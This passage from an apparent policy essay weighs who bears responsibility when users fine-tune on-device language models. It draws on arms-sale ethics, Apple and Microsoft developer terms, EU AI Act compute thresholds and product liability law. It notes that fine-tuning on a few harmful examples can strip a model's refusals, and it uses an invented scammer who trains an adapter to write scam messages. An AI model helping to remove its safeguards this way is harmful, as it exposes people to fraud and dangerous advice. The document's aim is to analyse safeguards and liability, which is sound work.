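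Glover is sceptical. He discusses a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but offer to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Williams claimed only that the answer wasn't obvious, not that Jim should refuse. Glover thinks that by refusing, Jim would put keeping his own hands clean above saving nineteen lives. He adds that we may admire the character of someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he made the wrong choice.

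A phone maker could make the same mistake if it withheld adapters on principle while expecting many of its customers to switch to models without filters. But unlike Jim, who knows what the soldiers will do, the phone maker can only guess what its customers would do.

### Foreseeability

Governments that sell weapons to oppressive regimes often say that another country would have supplied them. The political philosopher James Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, he quotes a British foreign secretary who, after Hong Kong's police had used British tear gas on protesters, said the police could have bought it from the United States.

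Christensen imagines an arms exporter whose evidence suggests that nobody else is offering the same weapons on the same terms. The exporter sells them anyway, and it later turns out that others were offering them. The sale made no difference, but the exporter had strong reasons not to make it. In another case, an official approves a sale without checking the evidence, which would have supported it. Christensen thinks the official still seems to have acted wrongly.

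A phone maker that released private adapters today would have been warned that fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, because Qi and colleagues published their experiments in 2023. It would have a better excuse for not knowing how much training on Ruth's emails would weaken her model's refusals, since experiments with harmless data disagree, but it could reduce this uncertainty by running its own tests. It also couldn't honestly claim to know that most users would otherwise have altered a model at home.

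A training tool does differ from tear gas in why people buy it. Christensen calls weapons "other-affecting" products because people buy them to affect others, whereas someone who buys a pizza mainly wants to eat it. A weapons seller should therefore expect its products to harm someone, but a phone maker can reasonably expect most users of its tool to be like Ruth. This makes the tool easier to defend, though the company still has to consider the minority like Derek.

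### Safeguards, profit and endorsement

In the replaceability argument, the choice is between offering the tool and not offering it, but the phone maker can also offer a safer version. If an overnight test would have warned Ruth that her adapter had weakened the model's refusals, and the company left it out to save a little work, the availability of open-weight models doesn't excuse the omission. Ruth wasn't going to use one of those models, so the relevant alternative for her was the same tool with the test.

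Failing to add a safeguard is probably the best reason to blame a company whose tool adds little harm overall. The easier to add and more effective the safeguard would have been, the stronger the reason. The reason is weaker if the safeguard would have made the tool much less useful, as uploading all of Ruth's emails for inspection would.

Profit is harder to assess. Christensen discusses the philosopher Victor Tadros's version of the Jim case, in which the soldier plans to kill one villager and will give Jim jellybeans if Jim does it instead. The villager dies either way, but Tadros thinks it would surely be wrong for Jim to accept. This suggests that profiting from a harm can be wrong even if the harm would have happened anyway.

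As Christensen notes, though, Jim gets the jellybeans only by killing the villager. Many arms sellers are paid whether or not anyone fires the weapons. A phone maker is more like these sellers, since it would earn just as much if nobody misused an adapter. Its position would be worse if it advertised the tool as a way to get answers the original model refuses to give, because some of its sales would then depend on misuse.

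The company's endorsement may also have an effect of its own, even if competitors offer the same tool. Christensen argues that an arms sale can harm its victims through what it expresses as well as through the weapons, so each sale adds a harm even if another supplier could have provided the same weapons. A phone maker that helps Ruth with her newsletter expresses nothing so hostile, but by putting a button in the settings, it suggests that retraining the model is normal and safe. Ruth would probably trust the button more than a script from the internet, and she might not think to check the result.

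According to *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, British politicians have argued that arming Saudi Arabia can be permissible or even laudable. A phone maker could similarly claim that its filtered tool does good by keeping people away from unfiltered models. This is possible under the formula, because added harm is negative when s is greater than c. But a company that makes this defense needs evidence for both s and c, and it has to keep its filter better than the alternatives.

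### What Apple and Microsoft ask of app makers

In its developer agreement, Apple defines an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model "for a purpose permitted by" its Acceptable Use Requirements, a separate list of rules for the Foundation Models framework. Apple (2025) uses the same definition in its agreement for companies that make apps for their staff. An adapter that Derek trained to write scams would presumably fall outside this definition, so he couldn't claim that Apple had permitted it.

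In the copy of Apple's terms in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, app makers also agree to follow the requirements and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of them. They must therefore take precautions even though Apple has its own filter. They also agree to keep their adapters compatible with the current version of the model. Now that Apple has ended its support, they can do this only by removing the adapters.

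Microsoft describes responsible AI as "a shared commitment" with its customers. It asks those who deploy Phi Silica to work out which laws apply to them, test the model on the kinds of prompts their users will write, and retrain an adapter if its behaviour worsens over time. In its guide to adapters, Microsoft tells customers to choose their training data carefully, audit the adapted model's output and give users clear information about it.

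| Task | Apple's toolkit | Microsoft's Phi Silica | Ruth's phone (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing suitable training data | The app maker | The app maker | Ruth |
| Testing the adapted model for safety | The app maker | The app maker | Nobody, unless the phone does it |
| Filtering prompts and replies | Apple, plus the app maker's own guardrails | Microsoft, at levels the app maker can adjust | The phone's developer |
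| Checking the model in use | The app maker, as far as its guardrails require | The app maker | Nobody |

This division of work makes some sense because app makers know what their apps are for and can see the training data, and many employ people who can test a model. Apple and Microsoft can't do this work as well without inspecting the data. But neither company's instructions guarantee that app makers will run the tests. An app maker in a hurry could read the instruction to evaluate for safety, try a few prompts and release the adapter.

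No app maker stands between Ruth and her phone's developer. The developer could put the same instructions in its terms of use, but Ruth could agree to them without knowing how to test for refusal loss. Apple already has usage terms for its AI features, including Siri. Such terms can reasonably forbid Derek to commit fraud, but they can't reasonably make Ruth responsible for a technical test that the phone could run for her. A company that removes the professional app maker therefore takes on more of the responsibility.

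### Who provides a modified model under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, who is usually its developer. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, among other things. Fine-tuning raises the question of whether Ruth or an app maker becomes the provider of a new model.

The European Commission answered this in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025). People who modify a model become providers only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, they compare their own training with a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models,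 which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* by the law firm Freshfields. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

An adapter comes nowhere near these thresholds. As a rule of thumb, full training takes about six operations for each weight and each token. Suppose Ruth's 800 examples contain 1,000 tokens each and her phone goes through them five times, the number of passes in the sample command in Apple's guide. For a model with three billion weights, the total is:

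6 × 3,000,000,000 × 800 × 1,000 × 5 = 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

This estimate is slightly too high, because LoRA needs less computation than full training. The threshold, a third of 10²³, is about 3.3 × 10²², or roughly 460,000 times the estimate. Ruth would have to repeat her overnight training every night for more than 1,200 years to reach it. An app maker training on 5,000 examples of the same length would use about 1/74,000 of the threshold.

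So neither becomes a provider under this test. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by another law firm, Orrick, interprets the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible for compliance when someone else's modification falls below the threshold. It notes a likely exception if a company puts the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark. An app maker that sold an adapted model as its own might therefore take on a provider's duties without doing much training.

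The threshold is a poor guide to safety because ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and training on them takes very little computation. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the one-third rule is a presumption, and the Commission will judge significant changes case by case. The Commission might therefore be able to treat a small but dangerous change as significant, although its own FAQ gives the compute test as the specific condition.

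Even above the threshold, most modifiers would have to document only their own changes and provide a data summary and copyright policy for the extra training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Anyone who crosses the higher threshold for a model with systemic risk has to meet all the duties for such models.

The phone's developer is a provider only if its original model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the main test as whether the model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or certain other content. By the same rule of thumb, a model with three billion weights passes 10²³ operations after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens. Developers often train recent small models on more tokens than that.

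The European Commission can fine providers and request access to their models for testing, and it set out detailed rules for doing so in 2026. It could use these powers to examine the phone's base model, but its tests wouldn't show how Ruth's adapter had changed the copy on her phone.

### Compensation for harm in the EU

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, rather than the AI Act, determines who pays when a defective product injures someone, and it expressly includes software. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

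An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable uses and its ability to learn or gain new features after sale. Showing that Ruth could have found a more dangerous model elsewhere would do little to help a phone maker, because the test concerns the safety of the product she used.

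Companies can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to someone else's change, or if it can supply updates. A phone maker that built the training tool would probably struggle to argue that Ruth's adapter was outside its control.

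The position is less clear for open-weight models. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which should protect a hobbyist who uploads an altered model but may not protect a company that publishes weights to attract customers. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. The courts have not yet decided whether an open licence amounts to consent to every later change.

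The directive wouldn't help Derek's victims, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not money lost to a scam. Ruth's son would have a better case if a dangerous answer made him ill. Even then, the company could argue that the harm came from information rather than a faulty product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was injured after a newspaper column advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. It ruled that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. It isn't clear whether courts would treat software that generates new advice the same way.

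Companies can't use a contract to exclude this liability to an injured person. Apple's or Microsoft's terms might still help either company recover money from an app maker that skipped its tests.

### Altered products in the United States

US law on this subject comes mainly from the states, and no court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable for a language model that a user has fine-tuned. Older cases about machines with missing safety guards offer some guidance, especially three from New York's highest court.

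In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after the factory had cut a hole in its safety gate. The court ruled that the manufacturer wasn't liable for an alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, however foreseeable the alteration was. The publisher of an open-weight model could argue that a person who removes the model's refusals is like the factory that cut the hole.

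Lopez v. Precision Papers (1986) involved a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court held that a manufacturer could be liable if it deliberately designed the product to be usable without the safety feature. A phone maker that offers a training tool might be closer to this case, because it supplied the means of altering the model. But it would reply that it designed the tool to change the model's style, and that the loss of refusals was a side effect.

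Liriano v. Hobart (1998) involved a teenager who lost part of his arm in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. The court decided that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard even if it isn't liable for the design. This suggests that a phone maker should at least tell Ruth that training can weaken refusals. A specific warning after a failed test would be more useful than a general one in the terms of use.

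Language models may be too different from machines for these cases to apply, and other states have different rules. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is even a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son's death, but that case concerned the company's own chatbot, not a version that a user had altered.

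### Who should have the duties?

Lawmakers could require phone makers to test private adapters, warn users and keep a filter running, without placing similar duties on publishers of open weights. The main argument for this is that phone makers can do all three, whereas publishers give up control of the weights when they release them, as *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023) notes.

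But if the duties are expensive, the phone maker may drop the tool, and some app makers would then move to open-weight models without a filter. A law meant to make private adapters safer could therefore increase the number of unfiltered models in use.

Bommasani and colleagues warn that making developers liable for altered versions of their models would burden open developers most, because users can modify open models to produce illegal content. They think this could damage competition, research and transparency without reducing risk much. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from altered copies.

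Bommasani and colleagues would often prefer to intervene downstream of the model. They argue, for example, that the dangerous part of a targeted scam email is usually the malicious software that comes with it. This doesn't fit Derek well, since he only needs to persuade a pensioner to send him money. Email filters and bank checks could still stop some of his scams, but they wouldn't help Ruth's son.

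Exempting open developers completely would also be a mistake. A company could then avoid its duties by publishing the weights and leaving users to train the model themselves, even though it would have less control than if it offered a closed tool with a filter. A company that took more care and offered the closed tool would have more legal obligations.

Lawmakers could instead tie each duty to the period when a developer has control. Before release, the publisher of an open-weight model would have to test what people could turn it into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The phone maker would have to run similar tests before launch and then maintain the filter for as long as it offered the tool. Neither would automatically be liable for every crime committed with an altered model.

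The burden of each duty would still matter. Ruth would lose nothing from an automatic refusal test on the phone, and the test is unlikely to make anyone switch to another model. A requirement to send all training data to the developer would be much more likely to make people switch, especially app makers with confidential data.
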